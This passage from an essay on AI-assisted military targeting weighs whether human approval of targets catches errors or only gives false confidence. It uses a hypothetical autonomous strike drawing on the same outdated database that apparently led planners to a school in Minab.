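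The right response depends on where the errors come from. If people misread accurate data because they have only a minute and are under attack, software may interpret the data better. If the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, or uses an old database entry, someone with other information needs the power to stop it. Delegating some of the work can also improve human judgement. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that in ideal conditions AI could handle technical detail and leave people more time for questions such as whether a strike is lawful. The Army corps that replaced 2,000 people with 20 could have kept a few hundred of them to check targets.

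If reviewers catch hardly any mistakes, a rule that a person must approve each target will do little to protect civilians and may give commanders false confidence. This weakens one argument for the rule. Such cursory approval also does little to satisfy those who think a target is owed a human decision for its own sake. Asaro, for example, requires the decision to be informed and considered, and a 20-second check does not meet that standard.

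None of this shows that the same armed forces would judge better when launching an autonomous weapon. A commander who authorises a deployment may have more time to think, but relies on the same databases and works for the same superiors, who may want results just as quickly. If planners at Central Command had sent an autonomous weapon to destroy military buildings in Minab, they would probably have drawn its search area from the same outdated entry that led them to the school. The weapon might have detected a football pitch full of children and held fire, but only if its designers had programmed it to do so.
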